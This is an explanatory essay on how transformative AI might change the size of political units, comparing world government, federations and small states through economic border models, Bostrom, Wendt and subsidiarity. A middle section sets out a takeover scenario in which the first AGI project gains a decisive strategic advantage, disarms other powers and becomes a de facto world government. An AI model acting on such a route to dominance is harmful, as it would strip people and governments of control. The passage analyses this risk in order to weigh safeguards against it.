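# World government, federations or many small states: the size of political units after transformative AI

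## What sets the size of a state

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and so can change the economy and the state as deeply as industrialisation did. Some of the people who expect it think it will push humanity towards one world government, others expect federations, and others expect many small jurisdictions that compete for residents. A jurisdiction is any body with authority to make and enforce rules, from a city to a world government. These predictions raise a much older question about why states have the size they have. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) recounts that Aristotle doubted a populous state could have good laws. James Madison argued in favour of large republics in 1787, on the grounds that a majority finds it harder to impose its will on a minority when the republic is large and varied.

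A state is sovereign when it holds final authority over its territory, so that no outside body has the right to overrule it. In a confederation, the members stay sovereign and delegate certain tasks to a common body, which depends on them for money and soldiers. The thirteen American states were a confederation in the 1780s, before the present constitution. In a federation, such as the United States, Germany or India, the central government and the member governments each hold powers the other cannot simply take away. The European Union is somewhere between a confederation and a federation. A world government would be a single authority over the whole planet that can enforce its decisions on every other body, and it could well be a federation. The United Nations is not a world government because it lacks that power of enforcement.

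The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 193 member states today. The number of states has both fallen and risen: Jaume Ventura and co-authors count 125 sovereign states in 1820 and only 54 in 1914. Today's states vary widely in population. India has 1.48 billion people in 2026, or 17.8 percent of humanity, according to Worldometer's *Population by country*, while Tuvalu, also a full UN member, has about 10,000. INED's *Projections by countries* puts the world total at 8.2 billion, so 193 equal states would have about 43 million people each. The typical state is much smaller. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) puts the median country's population at about 6 million in 2000.

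### Scale against disagreement

Economists explain the size of states by a trade-off. Much of what a government provides, such as a legal code, a currency, a foreign service or an air defence system, costs nearly the same however many people use it, so each taxpayer pays less when there are more of them. Spolaore observes that a single world government would be the most efficient arrangement if nothing else mattered.

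Disagreement affects the best size for a state when it concerns policies that everyone in the state must share, such as the official language or the criminal law. When people want different policies but must live under the same one, economists call the resulting loss a heterogeneity cost. It tends to grow as a state's population becomes larger and more varied.

The standard model of this trade-off comes from Alesina and Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). It represents the world as a line from 0 to 1, with people spread evenly along it. A person's position represents both where they live and what they want from a government, so people who live closer together want more similar things. People stay where they are, but borders can move. N countries of equal length divide the line. Each has one government, which sits in the middle because a majority would vote to put it there,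 and everyone in the country pays the same tax.

The size of a state then depends on the cost of running a government and the value people lose through distance from it. Each government costs k to run, however many people it serves. Each person loses ga for every unit of distance from the government, where g is the value of what governments provide and a is the share of that value lost per unit of distance.

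A country has length 1/N. Its farthest citizens live 1/(2N) from the capital, and the average citizen lives 1/(4N) away. Setting the world's population at 1, the total cost is

ga/(4N) + kN.

The first term falls as countries multiply and the second rises. The sum is smallest when the saving from one more country, ga/(4N²), just equals its price, k. That gives the efficient number:

N = √(ga/4k).

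Nobody is in a position to choose this number for the world, so the next step is to ask what voters would choose. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, let people redraw borders whenever a majority agrees in every country the change affects. Going from N to N+1 countries raises everyone's tax by k. It cuts the average distance from government by 1/(4N(N+1)). But it cuts the median voter's distance by 1/(2N(N+1)), which is exactly twice as much, and the median voter decides. With no risk of war, voters therefore stop at

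N = √(ga/2k),

about 41 percent more countries than is efficient.

Splitting a single world state in half shows where the factor of two comes from. New capitals at 1/4 and 3/4 replace the old one at 1/2. Everyone in the outer halves of the two new countries, half of humanity, is then a quarter of the line closer to government. The people in between gain less, and those near the old capital lose up to a quarter. Gains and losses cancel across this middle group, so the average person gains an eighth, while the voter who tips the majority gains a quarter. The split therefore passes over the opposition of people near the old capital, who end up worse off, whenever ga/4 exceeds k, even if ga/8 does not.

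For example, if ga is 40,000 times k, the efficient number of countries is √10,000 = 100, and the stable number is √20,000, or about 141.

| Case | ga/k | Efficient number | Stable number under voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40,000 | 100 | 141 |
| k falls to a quarter | 160,000 | 200 | 283 |
| a falls to a quarter | 10,000 | 50 | 71 |
| Both fall to a quarter | 40,000 | 100 | 141 |

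The figure of 40,000 is illustrative, not measured. With k set at 1, the total cost is 200 at the efficient number and about 212 at the voters' number, so the voters' mistake raises the total by only about 6%. With a single government for the whole line, the total cost would be 10,001.

In principle, a central government could pay outlying regions to stay. Spolaore explains why governments seldom do: nobody can measure how much a region dislikes its government, the money might flow from poor regions to rich ones, and the promise to pay is weak because a parliament can change a tax rate much more easily than a region can reopen the issue of secession. Outside guarantees can help make such promises more credible. After separatist violence in Italy's German-speaking province of Bolzano in the 1960s, Italy and Austria agreed in a 1971 treaty to give the province more autonomy and to send disputes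 to the International Court of Justice.

### Where AI enters

The table also shows why people who agree that AI will be transformative can disagree about its effect on borders. If AI systems did most of the work of tax offices, courts and ministries, k would fall, and places now too small to afford a full government could have one. If instead AI let one government find out what each district wants and serve each differently, a would fall, and large states would become easier to live in. If k and a fell by the same factor, there would be no reason for borders to move. k could also rise, if a state needed its own data centres and its own AI-run defences to count as sovereign.

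Alesina and colleagues found the same ambiguity for technical progress in general. In a world with trade barriers, higher productivity makes a large home market more valuable and so favours larger countries. If the same progress also lowers trade barriers, the net effect could favour either larger or smaller countries, and they note that cheaper government would make it even less certain.

### Trade, war and democracy

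Borders usually obstruct trade, so openness affects how large a country needs to be. In the 2004 model, long-run income per person is proportional to ω + (1 − ω)S, where S is the country's size and ω is openness, from 0 in a world without trade to 1 in a world without barriers. When ω reaches 1, size no longer affects income, because every firm sells to the whole world. The efficient number of countries becomes √((ga − 4(1 − ω)B)/4k), where B measures the income that depends on the size of the market. If B is 7,500 in the units of the example, the efficient number is 50 in a closed world, 79 in a half-open one and 100 in a fully open one.

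Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, was the richest country in the world per person in 2000, and Singapore grew faster than any other between 1960 and 1990. Across countries, Alesina and colleagues find that size helps growth more in closed economies and openness helps it more in small countries, though they concede that economists dispute how well such comparisons isolate the effect of trade. In the theory of Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2022), expanding trade at first favours larger countries, because countries merge to remove costly borders. Countries shrink only later, when they can form international unions that remove the cost of borders but leave the borders in place, so small states in this theory depend on a larger institution above them.

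The risk of war affects the size of states through defence spending. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, people meet at random with a sum e at stake for each. Two people from different countries fight over it with probability p, and the one whose country spends more on arms takes the larger share. Citizens of a big country meet fewer foreigners and split the defence bill among more taxpayers. A higher risk of war therefore favours larger countries, and the stable number of countries becomes √((ga − pe)/2k). Raising pe from zero to 20,000 in the example cuts the number from 141 to 100. A lower risk of war increases the number of countries, which is how Alesina and Spolaore explain the new states that appeared after the Cold War. But if a few large countries break into many small ones, there are more pairs of foreigners who might fight, so the total amount of conflict can rise even though each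 meeting is less likely to lead to a fight.

In the same formulas, when equal countries arm equally, none of them gains anything, so all defence spending is waste, and a single world government would eliminate it. Including this waste in the total cost, with pe at 20,000, lowers the efficient number of countries in the example from 100 to one, while voters still settle on 100. The saving is only about 1 percent, and it depends on the model's assumption that citizens of the same country never fight each other, which rules out civil war in a world state.

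Rulers have usually drawn the world's borders, so the economists also consider "Leviathans", rulers who want to extract as much as they can and need only keep some share δ of their subjects content enough not to revolt. The people near the capital are the easiest to please, and a ruler who can ignore everyone else loses little by holding a vast and quarrelsome territory. With free trade, the number of countries is √(δga/2k). In the example, this gives about 45 countries if rulers must satisfy a tenth of their people, 100 (the efficient number) if they must satisfy half, and 141 (the same number as under voting) if they must satisfy everyone. The economists therefore predict that democratisation leads to secessions.

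David Friedman, who reviewed Alesina and Spolaore's book *The Size of Nations* for the Independent Institute, doubts that a dictator needs to satisfy only part of the population. Anyone might turn assassin, so a dictator may have to keep everyone above some minimum level of welfare, in which case dictatorship yields the same small states as democracy. The disagreement is over δ, the share of the population a dictator must satisfy, which depends on how power works in practice and can't be derived from the model.

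### How far to trust it

The formulas look more exact than their assumptions justify. Friedman shows that the tendency towards too many countries depends on the burden of living far from the government rising in proportion to distance. If it rises faster than that, so that a few people at the edges suffer terribly under a government made for the centre, the majority will outvote them and keep the country too large. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, finds a similar reversal when each country can choose how much to spend. Stable countries are then too small if public services are close substitutes for things people could buy themselves, and can be too large if they are not. Berg and Kim (2016), in *Equilibrium National Border and Its Stability*, let spending grow with population and find that a border between two equal countries may not hold. If people on both sides are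 similar enough, a few people switching to the neighbouring country will increase its public services, and others will follow.

The central assumption, that government gets cheaper per person as states grow, also has weaker support than one might expect. Larger countries do spend a smaller share of income on government overall. But Friedman points out that Alesina and Spolaore's own data show no statistically significant saving per person in defence, where savings from size are most plausible. The data do show one in schooling, where size should matter less because even a small country has many schools.

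Evidence for the other half of the trade-off is better, though indirect. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, reviews work by Stelios Michalopoulos and Elias Papaioannou on Africa, where European governments drew most borders with little knowledge of who lived there. Ethnic groups split by those borders have suffered longer and more devastating political violence than groups that were not split. In the former Yugoslavia, measures of relatedness between ethnic groups helped to predict when each part broke away. Spolaore acknowledges that borders change too seldom for the usual statistical tests, so findings like these are about the best evidence available.

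The model assumes that all countries are the same size, which is a serious limitation when real ones range from Tuvalu to India. It also leaves out conquest. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues have since built a model in which states take land from their neighbours piece by piece. In their simulations, either terrain or the productivity of farmland is enough to explain why China unified and Europe did not, without any role for voting or the cost of ministries.

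The model also omits identity. It fixes each person's position on the line for life, but real loyalties change. Religion once settled borders in the Low Countries, where language now matters more. Governments encourage such changes. Spolaore notes that rulers who depend on broad consent have the strongest reason to make their people alike, whether through schools and propaganda or through repression. A state can therefore lower its own a, and a state with powerful AI might be very good at doing so.

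The basic model's most serious gap for choosing between world government, federations and small states is that each person on the line has exactly one government, so some powers cannot move to a higher level while others stay at a lower one. The model also omits spillovers, the effects of one jurisdiction's choices on people outside it, though Alesina and colleagues mention fisheries and global warming as cases where a larger authority may be justified.

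### The rival positions

Advocates of a world government start from spillovers. They argue that if one badly governed AI project can harm everyone, somebody must be able to stop it anywhere, whatever people lose by living under a distant authority. Federalists do not choose a single number of states. They want some powers at the top and the rest below, with a division that neither level can remove, so they must explain which powers go where. Those who favour many small jurisdictions care most about exit, people's ability to leave a government that serves them badly. Friedman pointed out that competition for citizens and capital is missing from the line model, which assumes every government already delivers what its median voter wants. More radical positions abandon the line model altogether. Some writers expect technology to free individuals from the territorial state, and others would let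 law and citizenship follow people wherever they live.

These camps disagree partly about facts. They disagree about whether AI can give a distant government the information it would need to rule well, which bears on the model's parameter a. They also disagree about whether AI will give one government enough force to dominate the rest, in which case borders will not be decided by vote. If AI can replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers, a ruler may need very few people, and residents' threats to leave may stop working just when small jurisdictions depend on them most. Having many jurisdictions also makes it more likely that one will break a common rule and host what the others forbid. Governments also make mistakes, which the model leaves out. A citizen of one of 141 countries can see whether something else works better in another country and perhaps move there, which would be impossible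 under a single world government.

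## The case for a world government

People who advocate or expect a world government rely on three arguments, which do not depend on one another. The first is that independent states cannot solve certain problems that could ruin all of them. The second is that history has been moving towards a world state for thousands of years and will eventually get there. The third and newest is that the first organisation to build a sufficiently capable AI may end up governing the world, whether or not anyone planned it. Only the first is mainly a reason to want a world government, and its best-known proponent stops short of recommending one.

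### Problems that states cannot solve alone

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A singleton could enforce only a few background rules and leave nearly everything else to the people inside it.

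Singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Arms races are the standard example. Bostrom's other examples are a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone is competing for, and competition that slowly selects for ways of life nobody would choose. He also worries that one state might use a technological breakthrough to take enormous wealth for itself. That could also create a singleton, but Bostrom thinks one set up before the breakthrough could share the gains more equally.

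In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes the case on grounds of survival. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. The urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom thinks that if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

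Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition" it is in today. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

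He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Route to devastation | Bostrom's example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few destructive people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
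| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that reasonable people overlook | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution from everyone who could use the technology |

AI could create a vulnerability of type 2a. Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Nobody in this scenario wants a disaster, and better policing within each country would not prevent one. Better policing might even make things worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

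Bostrom considers other remedies weak. He thinks halting technology would itself be a catastrophe, though it makes sense to avoid or delay particularly dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives does little about type 1 vulnerabilities, because very few destructive people may be enough to cause devastation. He guesses that halving their number would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. For type 2b, he suspects that half the world's population would take a harmful action to save as little as 1 percent of their annual income.

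The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems watch for preparations for mass murder. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. But if a single misuse of some biological technology could kill billions, the system would fail as soon as one country refused to take part, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. The argument therefore leads from surveillance to global authority, because somebody would have to be able to overrule that country.

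The forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's argument requires only a few. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment, which means over 8,000 people worldwide. That figure is a guess, but he points out that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The objection also doesn't apply to type 2a vulnerabilities, where ordinary fear and ambition are enough to cause a catastrophe.

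A more practical objection is that governments could wait until a black ball comes into view. Bostrom answers that agreements can take decades to negotiate, while the warning might come only days before the danger. He points out that the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament. The strength of this evidence depends on how close the world came to nuclear war. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a record of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 percent chance of avoiding it. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low.

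Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that if it is true, the world needs much stronger policing and global governance to be safe in general. This gives us a reason to want both, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether this reason outweighs the dangers, such as a captured world government that never permits experiments with anything better.

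Even if one accepts all of this, it supports much less than a world government in the usual sense. The authority would need to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but not to run schools or set taxes. Treaties with serious inspections might achieve part of this. The authority also wouldn't need to be legitimate. Bostrom says that, as far as this argument goes, a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone in an emergency would be satisfactory. Supporters of a democratic world government therefore need further arguments for democracy.

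### Wendt's argument from history

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form a singleton, partly because social organisation has grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. Alexander Wendt, whom *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes as perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations, goes further. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he guesses that a world state will take 100 to 200 years to emerge.

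Wendt uses "world state" to mean a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. This could be a fairly small institution. Countries could keep their own armies, cultures and local politics, as long as a common authority made the binding decisions about the use of force. Wendt's world state could easily be a federation with very few central powers.

Part of Wendt's argument is that wars between equals become more destructive over time. States that cannot trust one another have to arm, and each has an incentive to seek better weapons than its neighbours have. Rivals then copy the weapons that succeed. Wendt builds on Daniel Deudney, who argued that nuclear missiles have made states too small to protect their people, much as individuals were too weak to protect themselves before there were states.

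Wendt concedes that this is not enough. A state with nuclear weapons can deter attack far better than an individual in a lawless world can, and it may prefer a stand-off to giving up its sovereignty. States may also not trust one another enough to disarm before a common authority exists, even if every state would be safer under one.

The rest of the argument comes from Hegel. People want others to recognise them, and the groups they belong to, as subjects with rights. Someone can try to get recognition without giving it, as a slave owner does, but those who are denied it will eventually resist. Hegel adds that recognition has little value to someone who denies the worth of the person giving it. Wendt concludes that only equal recognition is stable, and that when two groups recognise each other, they begin to form a common identity. This shared identity is supposed to create the trust that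 fear of war cannot.

Wendt describes five stages towards a world state. At first, states treat one another as enemies with no rights. They then recognise one another's sovereignty, as European states did in 1648, but still fight limited wars. Because these wars kill people, citizens press their governments to settle disputes peacefully, which produces a world society. That society has no protection against a state that turns aggressive, so its members promise to defend one another. In the final stage, a world state makes that promise enforceable.

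This last step is the hardest to justify. If states already defend one another, they seem to have most of what they want, and Immanuel Kant thought that a voluntary federation of republics could be the final stage. Wendt replies that a sovereign state always keeps the right to change its mind and kill foreigners, so recognition that depends on its goodwill is never secure. Great powers have the least reason to give up this right, but he expects them to do so eventually because small states and terrorist groups will acquire more destructive weapons and smaller powers can combine against them.

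Wendt has some evidence for a trend towards a world state. He cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, adds that Europe has integrated and that great powers increasingly ask the United Nations to authorise their use of force, though he admits exceptions such as Kosovo and Iraq. But Britain has since left the European Union, and there are more than three times as many sovereign states as in 1914. Wendt explains that the new states came from colonised peoples' struggle for recognition, which people must win before they can join a larger union as equals. He may be right, but this explanation lets him count both mergers and break-ups as support, which makes the theory very hard to test against the number of states.

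The main objection is that Wendt leaves too little room for choice. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, accuses him of both relying on human agency and neglecting it. Wendt became known for arguing that states' identities and interests depend on how they choose to see themselves. If so, people who prefer their national identity might keep choosing it, and a world state would be possible but not inevitable. An essay at E-International Relations raises the related problem of path dependence. Small, nearly random events can set institutions on self-reinforcing paths, so there may be no single outcome.

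Wendt accepts that people's choices can speed the process up or hold it back, and that an outside shock, such as an asteroid, could stop it altogether. But his argument requires every lesser setback to be temporary, and the historical record can't establish this. By 2015 he had come to think that the explanation also needed a moral argument that a world state is desirable. The weaker claim that destructive wars and demands for equal treatment push states towards common institutions is much more plausible than the claim that a world state is inevitable.

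Wendt assumes that war will remain ruinous for both sides for a century or two while identities slowly change. If AI let one side win quickly and with few losses, that victory could produce a world government much sooner.

### World government as the default outcome

*AGI and World Government* (2026) is a short research note about that possibility from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work. The note is about what would happen if AGI led to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon far surpass human abilities.

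Even if the organisation that builds the first AGI knows how to make the system do what it is meant to do, it still has to decide which instructions or constitution the system should follow. The most obvious answer is to give its governing board the final say, including the power to interpret and change the constitution. The board would then control the AGI by default, along with any more powerful systems the AGI went on to build.

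If superintelligence followed quickly, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate all rivals. Forethought suggests it might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project would then in effect be the world's government, though it could still choose to share power, for instance by publishing its models.

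Forethought calls these examples speculative. How likely they are depends on whether the explosion is fast, sustained and concentrated. If progress is slow, competitors may catch up. If it soon levels off, the leading project may never be powerful enough to dominate. If that project still needs foreign suppliers, they can demand something in return. Forethought says that nobody knows how far these conditions will hold, and that the evidence doesn't rule out an explosion that is extremely fast, sustained and concentrated.

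The chance of a world government also depends on who builds the system. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own state has soldiers and can monitor and seize the company. A national project doesn't have that problem, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they got a copy of the AI. A consortium of governments would be harder to stop, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and could include the entire chip supply chain.

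### Forethought's design for the first project

Forethought then asks what sort of project would be best if it might end up governing the world. It describes its answers as weakly held and covers only part of the question. It claims that this scenario makes certain features more desirable than they would otherwise be, without claiming that they are desirable overall. Forethought says it doesn't plan to pursue the research further.

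The first recommendation is for a government to lead the project. A company would probably align its AGI to its chief executive or to its corporate governance. The chief executive could become a dictator by outwitting or ignoring the board, and otherwise a small group of shareholders would hold power. Democratic governments at least have practice controlling political power. Forethought also expects a government to take over a private project eventually, perhaps in a hurry and without involving other countries. It acknowledges that governments face fewer checks than companies, so a government project could concentrate power even more.

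The project should also be multilateral, so that turning it into an autocracy would require several governments to agree. In Forethought's example, each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to seize control and four must agree. If their intentions are independent, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. But if there were a 5 percent chance that a common cause, such as a war scare, would turn all the member governments authoritarian together, the risk would be at least 5 percent however many joined. Adding governments still helps, but probably much less than the formula suggests. A consortium is also harder for outsiders to stop, so making the project multilateral raises the chance of a de facto world government but lowers the chance that it would be a dictatorship.

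Forethought would limit control to a coalition of democracies. It names eight countries as the most likely members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Each leads in AI, is a close ally of the leader or makes essential parts of the chip supply chain. Forethought would make the arrangement explicitly interim, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began this way. Designing a good world government is very hard, and Forethought expects people to do it better later, with more time to think and help from advanced AI.

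Voting within the coalition is a harder problem. If every country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The United States would be unlikely to accept that, and it would not be very democratic. Weighting votes by population avoids this, but advanced AI could make populations grow extremely quickly, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. A country could then win control by growing its population fastest.

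Suppose a coalition has two members, one with 300 million people and the other with 100 million. If votes follow population and the smaller member starts doubling its population every year, it will have 400 million people and a majority after two years. This gives the larger member a strong reason to start doubling too. Forethought therefore proposes fixing the voting weights at the start. If the larger member always has three votes and the smaller one always has one, neither gains power by adding citizens, which prevents a population race.

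Fixed weights become unfair if populations change anyway. If the smaller country in the example grew to 3 billion people while the larger stayed the same, each of its citizens would have one-thirtieth as much voting power as a citizen of the other. Updating the weights would restart the race to increase population, but keeping them fixed would let a small minority outvote most of the coalition's people. Forethought admits the problem and treats it as another reason to keep the arrangement temporary.

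Countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible assurances that it won't violate their sovereignty later. This is partly for safety, because a country that expected to lose its independence might steal the AI, bomb the data centres or cut corners on safety to build its own system first. Forethought is still reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

### Whether the excluded could accept it

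A coalition of hundreds of millions of people would leave out roughly nine-tenths of humanity. India, the most populous country, is not among the eight likely members. Forethought's case for putting governments in charge relies on governments having more legitimacy than companies, but the United States government gets its legitimacy from American voters, who cannot give it a right to govern Indians or Nigerians.

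In his 2015 case for a world state, Wendt appeals to the democratic principle that those who hold power should answer to the people it affects, and asks why Iraqis had no say in the American decision to invade their country. If that principle already requires a world state, it surely also applies to a project that could disarm every army on Earth. A coalition that ruled outsiders without recognising them as equals would be what Wendt calls an empire, and he thinks people would eventually break it up. But if, as Bostrom suggests, future surveillance could make a singleton permanently stable, people might never be able to do so.

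Forethought replies first that a global democracy would be hard to achieve, because it would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. Pressing for it might lead the Americans to build AGI alone, which could bring an outcome much closer to autocracy. Forethought also argues that most of the benefit comes from getting away from rule by one person. Going from one person to 100 million is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. Forethought's concern here is the diversity of moral views among those who shape the long-term future, and it notes that neither system would represent future people, animals or digital minds.

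This is a reasonable argument about diversity, since the second billion people probably add fewer new moral views than the first million. But it doesn't answer the complaint about legitimacy, because people without a vote are just as entitled to one even if others share their opinions.

Forethought's most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more authoritarian than one with restricted membership. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents thought that a strong leader or the army could govern their country well, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. But respondents were asked about their own countries, and people who approve of a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one to rule the world. Forethought's list of surveyed countries also omits China and Russia. Restricting membership would reduce the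 danger but not remove it, because nearly a third of people in the proposed founding countries gave the same answer.

The best part of the reply is the offer of benefits and assurances, together with the time limit. Outsiders might reasonably prefer a share of the gains and a promise of independence to losing a race. But the promise has to be credible. When Italy promised autonomy to Bolzano, Austria and the International Court of Justice backed the agreement. Nobody of comparable strength would back the promises of a project with a decisive strategic advantage, and under the default arrangement the project's own board could change the AI's constitution. The assurances would therefore have to take effect before the project gained its advantage, in a form the board could not later undo.

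In Wendt's theory, an empire can become a stable world state by recognising its subjects as equals. A coalition of democracies could take that path by admitting the rest of the world when its interim term ended. Forethought proposes that the members bind themselves to renegotiate, but doesn't specify whether the excluded countries would have a vote on what comes next.

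## The case for federations that divide powers between levels

Wendt's world state could leave nearly everything except the use of force to its member countries, and federalists start from that possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, the philosopher Debra Satz calls the choice between today's sovereign states and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma. Another philosopher, Thomas Pogge, wants liberals to "leave behind all-or-nothing debates about world government". If they are right, the debate should be about which level holds which power.

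### Oates's theorem

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard argument for keeping powers local in 1972. According to his decentralisation theorem (quoted in full in von Hagen 2002, *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*), letting each jurisdiction provide the level of a public service that is efficient for its own residents is always at least as good as giving everyone the same level, and usually better. This holds if central provision saves no money and the service has no spillovers.

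Suppose two towns of equal size spray against mosquitoes. A town that buys q units of spraying gets a net benefit of vq − q²/2, where v measures how much residents want the service. In the first town v is 4, and in the second it is 8. Each town does best by buying v units, so they buy 4 and 8 and get net benefits of 8 and 32. A central government that had to provide the same amount in both towns would do best to provide 6 units in each, for net benefits of 6 and 30. The total falls from 40 to 36, but the uniform service would be better if a joint programme saved more than 4 in overheads.

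Mosquitoes also cross town boundaries. Suppose each unit of spraying gives the other town a benefit of s. Towns that decide alone ignore this benefit and still buy 4 and 8 units. A central government takes it into account and provides 6 + s units in each town. A third option is for the centre to pay each town a subsidy of s per unit and let it choose how much to buy. The towns then buy 4 + s and 8 + s units. The totals below leave out the subsidy because taxpayers pay what the towns receive.

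| Spillover per unit (s) | Towns decide alone | Same level everywhere | Towns decide, centre subsidises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 49 | 53 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 68 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 85 |

Uniform provision beats local choice once s is greater than 2, but sharing the power beats both whenever there is any spillover. This is the main economic argument for federalism. However, the centre has to know s, and towns that want a bigger subsidy have a reason to exaggerate it. Von Hagen cites a study by Robert Inman which found that American federal grants were very weakly related to spillovers. The centre could use a cruder method that needs less information, setting a minimum and letting each town add to it.

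Larger spillovers don't always favour central government. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that when local governments would spend more than a central one, larger spillovers can strengthen the case for local provision, because each place gains more from its neighbours' spending.

The theorem also assumes that a central government must provide the same level everywhere. If it could provide 4 units in one town and 8 in the other, it would do just as well as the towns. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, argues that this is unlikely because central agencies don't know what each place wants and voters press for equal treatment. Von Hagen thinks governments have more freedom than Oates suggests, and points out that West Germany defended its eastern regions more heavily than its western ones during the Cold War. AI might supply the missing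 information, but it wouldn't by itself stop voters from demanding equal treatment.

### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is the rule that a power belongs at the lowest level able to exercise it well. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union makes this a legal test wherever the Union shares power with its members. The Union may act only if the member states, including their regions and towns, cannot sufficiently achieve the goal themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects.

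The first half of the test matters more. As von Hagen explains, the lower level must be unable to do the job satisfactorily; it isn't enough that a higher level would do it better. This requirement is designed to keep power dispersed, even if that means some inefficiency.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for subsidiarity. One is effectiveness, which can favour a higher level as easily as a lower one. The other is that communities have an interest in governing themselves, even if somebody else would do it more efficiently. The second reason becomes much more important if a central government has very capable AI, because effectiveness alone might then favour giving that government every power.

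### Dividing power to protect liberty

Oates's theorem assumes that governments try to serve their residents. Madison worried more about governments and majorities that want to oppress people. In *Federalist* No. 10, he argued that the size and variety of a large republic offer one protection, because they make it hard for a majority to form and act together. In No. 51, he added a second protection, a "compound republic" in which Americans would give some powers to the states and others to the federal government, and each would divide its share among separate branches. The two levels would then restrain each other. Modern communications have weakened the first protection, since people with a shared grievance can now find one another within hours, but the second never depended on slow communication.

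The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom wanted to go well beyond two levels. They favoured what they called polycentric governance, in which many independent bodies of different sizes make decisions and their territories can overlap. Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004), in *Designing Federalism*, quote Vincent Ostrom's complaint that people trivialise federalism when they apply it only to state and national governments. Elinor Ostrom's studies of American police in the 1970s found that small departments often patrolled neighbourhoods better than large ones did, while crime laboratories worked well when they served a wider area. So even a single service may have parts that belong at different levels. Rost adds that polycentric systems have spare capacity and room for experiments, and that a single higher authority would reduce both.

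In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*, Pogge (1992) applies a similar idea to the whole planet. He proposes a "vertical dispersal of sovereignty", in which people would be citizens of their town, province, state, region and world at once, and no level would dominate. Kant rejected a world government as dangerous but doubted that a loose league of states could secure peace. In *Europa y una federación global*, Pogge (1997) argues that Kant missed the solution because he wrongly believed that sovereignty could not be divided.

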